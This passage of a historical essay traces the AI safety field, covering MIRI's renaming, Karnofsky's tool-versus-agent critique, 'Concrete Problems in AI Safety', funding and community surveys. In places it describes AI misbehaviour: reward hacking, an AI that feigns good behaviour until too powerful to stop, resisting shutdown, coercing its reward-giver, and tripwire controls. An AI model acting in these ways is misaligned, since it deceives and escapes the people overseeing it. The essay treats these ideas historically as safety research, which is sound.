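Several people who want strict limits on AI are otherwise suspicious of the state. Yudkowsky has described himself as a small-l libertarian. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes much regulation, from housing to shipping, but supports it for the most advanced AI. Buterin, a MIRI donor, would try legal liability first, but in January 2025 he proposed that the world should also have the means to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

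They can defend the exception using premises the Extropians shared. Max More wanted people to judge risks for themselves and take responsibility for the outcome. That works for someone who tries an experimental drug and bears the risk personally, but a company that builds a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people who never accepted it. He also preferred the common law, which makes people pay for injuries in proportion to how foreseeable they were. But nobody can sue after human extinction, so the threat of lawsuits deters developers much less than it should. Even most advocates of a minimal state think it should protect people from being killed by others.

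Objectors answer that the exception could become so broad that the rule no longer matters, since anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can claim that their case is special. They add that a government that counts chips and forbids research may keep those powers after the danger has passed. Some former Extropians, including More, reject a treaty for similar reasons. Delay also leads to deaths, as Bostrom argued in his 2026 paper.

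The argument from consent seems right to the extent that the danger is real. Libertarians already accept that a person may not store explosives in a block of flats. They disagree about whether AI resembles the explosives, and their political philosophy can't settle that. The worry about permanent powers is strong, and is a reason to write an expiry date or a regular review into any agreement. More's own trigger for reconsidering restrictions would be adequate for this purpose.

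The calls of 2026 are milder than Yudkowsky's TIME article, which demanded a shutdown. "Pacing the Frontier" in July and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September both have titles about speed. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

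Amodei has a documented link to the older circle, since he took part in the 2011 telephone call about the Singularity Institute's merits. The call shows that he knew the institute's arguments, but it isn't evidence that he adopted them, and by 2026 he had plenty of other reasons to worry, including the capabilities of his own company's systems. The strategy of that company, Anthropic, is in some ways closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 plan than MIRI's current strategy is. Anthropic's founders reasoned that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have careful people at the front.

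## Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

MIRI dropped the word "Singularity" from its name a decade before it began asking governments for a treaty. It announced the new name on 30 January 2013, eight weeks after Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference. Ray Kurzweil had co-founded that school in Silicon Valley in 2008 to teach entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. The official reason for the change was that people confused the two organisations, but the institute's director had already been collecting new names for another reason.

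### The request for names

In June 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) on LessWrong. The post began with a story about a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a criticism of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change, although the summary didn't mention accelerating change.

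Muehlhauser blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that "singularity" used to mean an intelligence explosion or the arrival of machine superintelligence, but most people now took it to mean accelerating change. An AI could start improving itself even if computers stopped getting faster on schedule, so the institute was being judged on a theory it didn't need. A friend in Britain never used the word when he talked about AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

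Muehlhauser suggested four names: The Center for AI Safety, The I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. He said that the idea of changing the name was not originally his. He also said the change would almost certainly not happen within a year, but it happened in seven months.

Many readers liked "Center for AI Safety" because it was plain and accurate. One reader had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Readers warned that few people had heard of I. J. Good, that "Beneficial Architectures" sounded like research on earthquakes or bridges, and that "Friendly" might suggest androids designed for companionship. Some wanted to keep the old name, which attracted clever people who enjoyed strange ideas about the far future. One reader thought a few anecdotes were poor grounds for an expensive and risky change when a clear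 tagline might be enough.

A hostile commenter argued that the odd name helped outsiders easily recognise a crank organisation. The commenter called "Center for AI Safety" "nothing short of lying" because it would suggest work on things like self-driving cars, which the institute neither did nor planned to do. Other readers asked a moderator to step in, but one conceded that an organisation looks suspicious when it picks a more euphemistic name. Another reader, who was not speaking for the institute, had suggested "Center for Emerging Technology Safety", arguing that accuracy mattered less than whether donors and employees could brag about the name at dinner parties. This was the kind of reasoning the hostile commenter objected to.

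The institute used none of the four names. A different organisation, founded in 2022, is now called the Center for AI Safety.

### The sale

Singularity University had first offered to buy the Summit in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The institute decided to negotiate in mid-2012, as Muehlhauser later wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. He asked LessWrong for names at about the same time but didn't mention the offer, perhaps for ordinary reasons of confidentiality. The readers who debated the name therefore lacked an important fact. One of them suggested separating the Summit from the AI work, and another replied that the institute depended on the Summit for much of its revenue.

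On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it was acquiring the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the address singularity.org. In the press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would prevent confusion. He had made a blunter version of this complaint in June. He gave supporters the same reason in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), and added that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement and would now spend a much larger share of its funds on research.

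Staff at the institute found that journalists regularly confused it with Singularity University. When a staff member told one man that the university had bought the Singularity Summit, he wrote back offering the institute a product, thinking the institute had bought the Summit. The institute had added to the confusion by listing Kurzweil on its own board. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's history of the two organisations, had read the board's minutes and wrote that Kurzweil apparently didn't know he was a member for most of that time.

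When the institute announced its new name, MIRI, it gave another reason, from market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general, like those of most university laboratories. The announcement doesn't include the number of people asked or the names tested.

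Singularity University wanted the institute to take a new name because of brand confusion, and it considered the old name worth paying for. The institute was willing to give up the name because, according to the June post, it had become a liability with the researchers the institute most wanted to reach. Without the offer, the change would probably have come later, since Muehlhauser had expected to wait at least a year and the institute would have gone on running the Summit.

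*The Singularity Wars* celebrates the sale as an example of the economist Ronald Coase's idea that when bargaining is easy, a right ends up with whoever values it most. It also welcomes the removal of two taboo terms, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". Software companies had avoided the latter since the early 1990s, when the field's reputation collapsed, while "machine intelligence" was too rare to have acquired a bad reputation. Its one reservation is that the new name would suit any AI research group, including one rushing to build the kind of AI that MIRI feared.

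It's hard to tell whether the new name worked. The institute's website had about 14,800 visitors a month at its old address and 28,600 at the new one, but the institute had also redesigned the site and made more use of social media. These figures also don't show whether AI researchers had become more willing to read the institute's work.

### Bostrom's move away from transhumanism

Bostrom began distancing himself from transhumanism earlier and did so more gradually. Transhumanists themselves had already sought academic respectability through the World Transhumanist Association. When Bostrom set up his Oxford institute in 2005, it was called the Future of Humanity Institute. The name was partly his choice, but Martin and the university also had to accept it, and both would have been less willing to support an Institute for Transhumanism.

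Bostrom didn't hide his transhumanist background. He published his history of transhumanism in the year the Future of Humanity Institute opened, and the institute's early work was on human enhancement. In 2013, *The Singularity Wars* still described the institute as researching "various transhumanist topics" along with existential risk. Bostrom eventually left the World Transhumanist Association. It renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, so even the organised transhumanists wanted a softer label.

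The change in how Nick Bostrom defined existential risk is more revealing. In his 2002 paper, one kind of existential catastrophe was a future in which people survive but never develop into "posthumanity". In his 2013 paper, which appeared in a policy journal, the corresponding catastrophe is that humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which he defined as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

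The second version is much easier to accept for someone who doesn't want to become posthuman. It also differs in substance, because a technologically mature civilisation might decide to leave human nature alone, and Bostrom's 2013 definition wouldn't count that decision alone as a catastrophe. But such a civilisation would still have the means to do almost everything the Extropians had hoped for, so Bostrom hadn't given up the transhumanist future.

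### New words for the Singularity

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because, he wrote, people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired utopian and almost religious associations that had nothing to do with his argument.

The closest substitute was Good's older phrase "intelligence explosion", which describes a specific mechanism. The Singularity Institute's staff had used it in the title of a research paper before the sale. Muehlhauser's online book was still called *Facing the Singularity* in January 2013 but became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* later that year. The book consisted of material he had already written, so its argument changed far less than its title.

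Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference on nanotechnology, but few people noticed. A few years later, Shane Legg suggested the phrase to Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem. Both men had worked on the edges of the Extropian world. They wanted to distinguish their goal from the narrow programs that most AI researchers were building, not to escape their old circles. The term, which companies now put in their mission statements, owes its success partly to them.

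Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy popularised the term "transformative AI" in 2016, defining it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on effects, so people could use it without first agreeing on whether a machine had matched the human mind. It also covers both welcome and unwelcome transitions, unlike "Singularity" as singularitarians used it.

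By 2024 "AGI" had the same problem as "singularity", the word it had helped to replace. In his essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei preferred "powerful AI" because he thought "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered science-fiction baggage. Muehlhauser had said much the same about "singularity" twelve years earlier. They wanted different things from their new terms, and there is little sign that they coordinated.

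### Professionalisation or concealment?

MIRI may have changed its name as part of ordinary professionalisation, since it was becoming a research institute and had good reason to take a research institute's name. Muehlhauser was also building a donor database, improving the accounts and handing over activities that weren't research. The institute's rationality training went to the Center for Applied Rationality, and it sold its conference to Singularity University. The media director left in January 2013, which Muehlhauser attributed to the sale and to major changes in the institute's public communications.

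On the other reading, the institute hid unchanged aims behind a bland name. Its aims had changed little. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the 2013 mission statement, which still allowed the institute to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary. The name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" doesn't reveal that aim. Gleiberman more broadly accuses effective altruism of disguising its aims.

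MIRI also changed how it approached strangers. In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which presented its mission, from indirect outreach, which presented ideas such as effective altruism, applied rationality and global catastrophic risks that might make people readier to accept the mission later. MIRI gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks containing the first 17 chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Muehlhauser found that the story was the most common first contact among people who later donated or did research, and concluded that the indirect approach worked better.

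But the institute published all of this, so it probably wasn't trying to keep it secret. When it announced the new name, it said that its mission "remains the same", and Muehlhauser explained the outreach policy on its website. A weaker charge fits the evidence better: MIRI deliberately gave newcomers an easier first impression and left the stranger claims for later. Most universities, charities and churches do something similar. The practice becomes deceptive if people give money or take a job before they learn what the organisation is for.

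The records that could settle this are mostly private. The market research could show whether people were asked which name best described the institute's work or which one made them least suspicious. Early job interviews and grant applications could show whether MIRI told recruits and funders that it might one day build a superintelligence itself. In describing the sale, the institute told supporters about a "Friendly AI team" and the public about a "technical research program" that was hiring mathematicians. But the public statement also said that the institute had been founded to study self-improving AI, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

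The institute's account of its own past is slightly better evidence of concealment than its new name. In its December 2012 newsletter, the institute claimed to have argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. It was warning about badly designed AI by 2001, but its founders had set out to build a self-improving AI, and its early appeals to donors stressed the benefits. The newsletter left out this early enthusiasm. But the old essays were still publicly available, and the institute moved its money and staff into research as it had said it would. Professionalisation explains more of what happened than concealment does, though the institute also deliberately softened some of its presentation for outsiders.

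### The return of "superintelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies had already made the word "superintelligence" familiar. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

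MIRI never tried to avoid the word "superintelligence". In 2013 it described its subject as "superintelligence control", and its main research agenda the following year had the word in its title. It did drop "Singularity", which has had a smaller revival than "superintelligence", for instance in Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

Still, the accord weakens the general case for cautious language. The idea of machines far cleverer than any human sounded just as odd in 2012 under either name, yet by 2026 a president could sign a document about them without anyone linking him to Kurzweil. The stigma must have come partly from who was speaking, a small institute with few credentials and no working system to show. Muehlhauser may still have been right to change the name when he did, because he needed researchers in 2013 and couldn't wait for the technology to make his subject respectable.

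An AI safety organisation gains much less today by avoiding the word "superintelligence". It may soon have a different reason to avoid it, if companies use the word for so many products that it becomes as vague as "singularity" did.

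## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the arrival of machine learning researchers and effective altruists

A month before Muehlhauser asked LessWrong for a new name, Holden Karnofsky told the same readers that the Singularity Institute was probably having no effect on the risk of human extinction, and that if it had any effect, it was increasing the risk. He didn't dismiss the danger itself. He had written for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off.

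### Karnofsky's case against the institute

The institute planned to develop a theory of Friendliness and then build an AI based on it, or persuade others to. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to suppose that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that such an AI was safe. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

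Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. He called software like Google Maps a "tool" because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and he saw no reason a very intelligent program could not. People might use such a program to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theorising unnecessary. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

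Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. He wrote that it still lacked impressive endorsements, and that its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that the institute's own leaders rejected it too.

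After reading a draft, Muehlhauser agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence and said it had not clearly answered the others in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he became director. Most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

In reply to the argument about tools, Yudkowsky pointed out that much software, such as a car's stability control, already acts without asking anyone. He also thought that displaying a plan was harder than it sounded. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein it predicts will cure cancer, people can't check the prediction themselves and have to trust it. If the programmers tell the AI to make its plans understandable, it has to model the user's mind and choose what to say for its effect on that mind. The programmers would then face many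 of the same problems as people building an agent.

A systems administrator wrote in the comments that once he had a program that answered a question reliably, he usually went on to let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same. They first released language models that answered questions, then let them browse the web and run code. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could start as a tool, but little stopped developers from then giving it the power to act.

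### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had wrongly assumed AI researchers had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to share them. His best guess at their reason for not worrying had been the difference between tools and agents.

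A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, describes how that guess turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular counterargument. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's values was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

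He had also learned more about reinforcement learning. He now thought it might be much easier to build an agent this way than a tool, and that it would be extremely hard to see how the program reached its decisions.

Karnofsky had changed his mind about the problem more than about the institute's plan for solving it. He still valued feedback from experience and thought effective altruists gave it too little weight. He went on to fund mostly work that researchers could test.

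### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

Karnofsky's staff had paused their investigation of AI risk to wait for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Reports from the meeting convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. An open letter followed, calling for research on how to get AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, and thousands of people signed it. Karnofsky did not read the letter as an endorsement of *Superintelligence* because its wording was so broad, which presumably also made it easier to sign.

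Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and Open Philanthropy added more. In July 2015, the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects in its first round of grants. Competitive grants gave researchers who worried about looking unserious a respectable reason to work on AI safety. One grant supported Paul Christiano at Berkeley, who soon co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that did most to explain the subject to machine learning researchers.

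### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of AI systems. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposes experiments that researchers could run immediately.

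| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Have an agent move a block past obstacles that nobody told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if its reward depends on seeing no mess | Give agents a way to distort their own perceptions, and see whether they use it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone, because asking people about every object takes too long | Show the agent its reward in only a tenth of training episodes |
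| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens | Build simulated worlds with dangers that a clever agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Test whether a speech system knows when noise or an accent is defeating it |

The problems are harder than they look in the robot example. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot according to how much the office has changed from its starting state. But the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else, including people moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That removes other people's changes from the penalty, but standing still is a poor standard of safety for a robot carrying a heavy box.

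Distributional shift means that a system meets different situations in use from those in its training. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that an office cleaning robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. One remedy is to count each training example p\*(x)/p₀(x) times, where p₀(x) is how often an input x occurred in training and p\*(x) is how often it occurs in use. If pets appear in 1% of the training pictures and 10% of the pictures from the real office, each training picture of a pet counts ten times. This works only if the right response to a given picture stays the same, which nobody can check without labelled examples from the new setting. Reweighting also cannot help if, as in the robot's case, there were no pets in training.

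### What the paper left out

Very little of this would have surprised an engineer, which was intentional. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoids most of the subjects that had occupied the singularitarians and Bostrom.

| Older subject | Treatment in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | An "extreme scenario" that one need not invoke |
| Intelligence explosion and takeoff speed | Absent; the authors expect AI to become more capable and autonomous, and give no pace |
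| Human extinction | Absent; the risk of "larger accidents" is hard to gauge |
| The far future and the cosmic endowment | Absent, apart from a mention of concern about powerful AI's "longer-term implications" |
| Whose values an AI should serve | Absent; the designer's intentions set the standard |
| An AI that resists being shut down | One parenthesis, which calls it an interesting problem in its own right |

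"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside because discussing it could lead to imprecise speculation, and treated accidents in ordinary systems as a more productive subject. Near the end, the paper described the institutes of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as part of a "Futurist Community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

Some of that community had nonetheless helped with the paper. The acknowledgements thank Karnofsky, Shane Legg and Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Christiano had also done mathematics with MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser mentions that "Paul", almost certainly Christiano, was developing work from one of MIRI's workshops.

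"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out extinction, perhaps because its authors disagreed with the futurists, or because they wanted to reach colleagues who would have stopped reading if it came up. They said only that their research would probably be useful against many risks, "both short- and long-term". People who feared extinction and people who thought that fear was silly could both agree with this.

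### Reward hacking before 2016

Bostrom had described something close to reward hacking in *Superintelligence*, which he called "perverse instantiation". An AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, satisfying the words of its goal in a way the programmers never wanted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines reward hacking as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". It cites Bostrom's book elsewhere. It also calls reward hacking a generalisation of "wireheading", a word from science fiction for wiring up the pleasure centres of one's own brain, and credits MIRI with work on it.

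The idea was therefore largely restated in new terms, which changed it. Bostrom's AI understands what its programmers meant but doesn't care, and it may behave well until it is too powerful to stop. The cleaning robot doesn't need to be that cunning, and its designers could catch many of its tricks in testing. The paper also gives a real example from research on evolving circuits, in which a circuit that was supposed to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

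"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" went further than Bostrom had in explaining how the failure arises and what to do about it. It listed six general causes, including rewards that depend on imperfect sensors and measures that stop being reliable once a system is trained to maximise them. It also suggested ten partial remedies. The paper kept some of the old fear, warning that if a human supplies the reward, the agent could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

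As one remedy, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. A similar idea appears in earlier correspondence published by GiveWell (2011), in which Karnofsky heard a proposal, apparently from Jaan Tallinn, for hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. Amodei could have picked up the idea in 2011, when he joined Tallinn and Karnofsky's first call, or from *Superintelligence*, which also discusses tripwires. The exact route is uncertain, but both sources belong to the same circle.

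Safe exploration and distributional shift have a different origin, since engineers and statisticians had already studied both for years. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. It listed both alongside reward hacking, which showed machine learning researchers that some of them were already working on AI safety.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticises the original paper's framework from the opposite side to the futurists. It compares three of the five problems with real cases and finds aspects of the harm that the framework doesn't adequately address. A reader who cares most about present-day harm could find the original paper's example of a cleaning robot almost as hypothetical as a superintelligence.

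### How far the newcomers outnumbered the old circle

Funding shifted first, and the table lists some of Open Philanthropy's largest grants for work on AI risk. The figures for OpenAI and Georgetown come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Type of recipient | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | OpenAI | $30 million (2017) |
| University policy centre | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years (2019) |
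| University institute with Extropian roots | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | £14.9 million (2017 and 2018) |
| Independent institute with Extropian roots | MIRI | $15.9 million (total by April 2026) |

The Georgetown grant was about three and a half times everything MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy. The two older institutes got about 30% of the money in the table, with pounds converted at roughly the exchange rates of the time. Their share of all the safety grants is probably lower, because the table leaves out many smaller grants to universities and newer groups. From 2018, Open Philanthropy also paid for annual AI fellowships.

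The number of full-time staff at organisations devoted to AI safety also grew, from about 400 in 2022 to roughly 1,100 by September 2025. Technical staff rose from about 300 to 620, and staff in governance, policy and advocacy rose from about 100 to 489. The kind of work that the Extropians had most distrusted therefore grew fastest, though part of the increase may come from a more thorough count.

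These totals are rough. They come from a list of organisations, so they miss people who do safety research elsewhere. The list gave one Berkeley group ten technical staff, but a member of the group thought it had about 18. The list also counts one organisation twice and includes policy institutes where only some of the staff work on advanced AI. I trust the direction of growth more than any single number.

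The dilution is clearer in the subjects people work on than in the totals. Of the 620 technical staff, only eight belong to groups listed under "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of ideal agents that MIRI had pursued. Another 122 belong to groups listed under interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. MIRI itself is listed with five people, all in advocacy.

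The list doesn't record where anyone trained, but it does show that about 130 of the technical staff, or a fifth, work in 15 university groups, mostly led by professors of machine learning or related subjects. Students in these groups learn to run experiments and publish at conferences, whereas Yudkowsky taught himself and Bostrom came from philosophy.

*Timeline of AI safety* describes the years from 2013 to 2022 as a period of "separation from transhumanism". That description fits the people who received grants better than the people who awarded them. The old transhumanist circle was a small part of the field by then, but Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, had joined Open Philanthropy and was helping to decide which newcomers got funded. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his username, he corrected misconceptions about "our AI-related grantmaking".

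### What the laboratories kept and rejected

Most of what the 2016 paper left out has since returned. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky also joined, and leading researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now write openly about an intelligence explosion. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), the interviewer reports Karnofsky's view that humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. His proposals are comparatively modest. He wants companies to develop cheap safety measures others might adopt, try out policies regulators could later require, and collect data on what AI can do.

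Researchers at AI labs still use "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", while "Friendly AI" and "coherent extrapolated volition" are mostly of historical interest. "Alignment" has become the most widely used of these terms, perhaps because it can apply to both a chatbot that follows instructions and a superintelligence that spares humanity.

Newcomers have most often rejected the concept of AI as a maximiser of one explicit goal. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* traces this concept to the period when people first worried about AI and could hardly imagine a general intelligence working any other way. Language models learned to write and program without anyone giving them a goal for the whole world. But the older worry remains, because companies also train these models with reinforcement learning and use them as agents, and a system can pursue a harmful goal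 without being a perfect maximiser.

*How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes a similar change in a researcher who started a doctorate in 2018. The researcher had shared MIRI's outlook and pictured future AI as something like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that searches explicitly through possible moves. They now expect a slower takeoff that depends on fewer new insights, but expect advanced AI sooner. They no longer hold MIRI's picture of how AI would work, but the problem feels no less urgent to them.

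Some insiders regard the field's growth as a success. In Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the pet concern of "a few weird transhumanists" became a respectable, well-funded field with safety teams at the big laboratories. In his account, everyone reports slow but encouraging progress except the field's founder, Yudkowsky, who says that the problem is harder than they think and that their clever solutions will fail.

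In 2012 Karnofsky complained that an untested theory would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky has nearly the opposite complaint, that results from tests on weak systems will not carry over to the first dangerous one. If only Karnofsky is right, the arrival of people who run experiments was what the field most needed. If both are right, neither MIRI's mathematics nor the laboratories' experiments would be enough, and MIRI now argues for a halt from roughly that position.

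## Who takes part: surveys from transhumanist groups to AI safety

The machine learning researchers who joined AI safety after 2015 changed its methods. It is harder to tell how much they changed what kind of people work in it, because nobody has randomly sampled the field or the groups it grew out of. The only data are membership counts and questionnaires that people chose to fill in.

In February 2001 a subscriber asked whether any women on the Extropians list shared his outlook. E. Shaun Russell, the Extropy Institute's operations officer, found that 12.6% of paying members were women. That December, Russell (2001), in *Re: Local Groups Wanted!*, sorted recent members by where they lived. About 87% were in the United States, and 32% in California alone.

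The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) polled its members too. Hughes posted the political results in *Politics of the WTA* (2006) to show that the association wasn't socialist. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) gave the results on religion and dated the first survey to 2004 instead of 2003. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds 2008) reported on a third survey. LessWrong began surveying its readers in 2009, and effective altruists began surveying their movement in 2014.

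In the table, dashes mark gaps.

| Group and year | Respondents | Recruited from | Men | Age | Country and education | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute, 2001 | All paying members | Membership records | 87% | — | 87% US | — | — |
| Extropians list, 2002 | Not stated | Open poll | Over 80% | 58% aged 16–30 | Most had some postgraduate education | 56% libertarian or anarchist | — |
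| WTA, 2003 and 2005 | Over 1,100 in all | Members | — | — | 45% US | 22–23% libertarian, 14–17% socialist | 62% secular, 24% religious or spiritual |
| WTA, published 2008 | — | Members | 90% | — | — | — | — |
| LessWrong, 2009 | 166 | Readers | — | — | — | 45% libertarian | — |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 1,090 | Readers | 89% | Mean 27 | — | — | — |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 1,503 | Readers | — | — | — | 39% social democratic, 28% liberal, 25% libertarian | — |
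| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | Readers | — | — | 70% had a bachelor's, master's or doctorate | 34% libertarian, 27% liberal, 16% social democratic | — |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | Readers, through several adverts | — | Mean 31 | — | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democratic | — |
| Effective altruists, 2014 | 863 gave their gender | The movement's own channels | 76% | Mean 27 | — | — | — |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | The movement's own channels | 69% | Mean 32 | Of those naming a university, nearly 80% named one in the world's top 200 | 70% left or centre-left, 7% libertarian, 4.5% right | Not asked |

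AI safety has no regular census. In 2024 the software company AE Studio separately surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists. The two samples totaled about 375 people, all volunteers (Berg 2024, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). The LessWrong surveys are a poor substitute, since only 32 respondents in 2022, or 18% of those who named an occupation, worked in AI (*2022 Survey Results*).

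### How volunteering distorts the figures

The Extropy Institute's count covers only people who paid. Amara Graps, an astronomer who had been in and out of the group for years, wasn't among the women Russell counted because she hadn't paid (Graps 2001, *re: anybody out there?*). Graps and Russell both remembered the audiences at the institute's conferences as about one-third women. Chris Rasch (2001), in *Re: anybody out there?*, suspected that many of these women had come to humour a partner, but Graps, who had attended three of the conferences, said most had not. The true share of women among active Extropians was probably between an eighth and a third.

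The count by location is also skewed. Russell knew of many Extropians in Sweden and Australia who had never joined, so Americans made up a smaller share of the movement than of its membership.

The 2002 poll probably overstates the shares of men and libertarians, because people who had left the list could not easily vote. Hughes, who reported the poll, wrote that the list was often full of vicious attacks on people who disagreed, and that some women had left because of the adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. The WTA's surveys may instead understate the share of libertarians, since the group's founders wanted a home for people who found the Extropians too libertarian.

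LessWrong's results depend on who hears about the survey. *2023 Survey Results* (2024) shows that the number of respondents rose to 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 61 in 2020. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in one place at a time and counted the new responses over the next day or two. The libertarian share fell by nine points between 2022 and 2023. Only about 165 people answered the politics question in 2022, so chance alone could move that year's figure by seven points in either direction, and the new adverts could account for much of the rest of the fall.

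Organisers of the effective altruism survey suspect that it misses people who are only loosely involved. The number of people answering its gender question fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, so even a stable percentage may describe a different group.

### Women in the movement and in the subjects it recruits from

Before Russell gave his figure, a member of the list had guessed that no more than about 10% of the institute's members were women. The institute drew its members from computing, science and libertarian politics, and the same person estimated that women made up less than 30% of people in computing and less than 20% of libertarians. The guess was close to the real figure of 12.6%, which suggests the imbalance came largely from where the Extropians found their members.

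But the Extropians had even fewer women than those subjects. Women earned roughly 28% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2001, and about a third of those in philosophy. Physics is a closer match. Graps recalled that about one in ten students in her American physics courses was a woman.

Women's share of computer science degrees had dropped to about 18% by 2011, but women made up only 8.4% of respondents to that year's LessWrong survey. The organiser called the results "abysmally male-dominated", though women's share of respondents had tripled since 2009.

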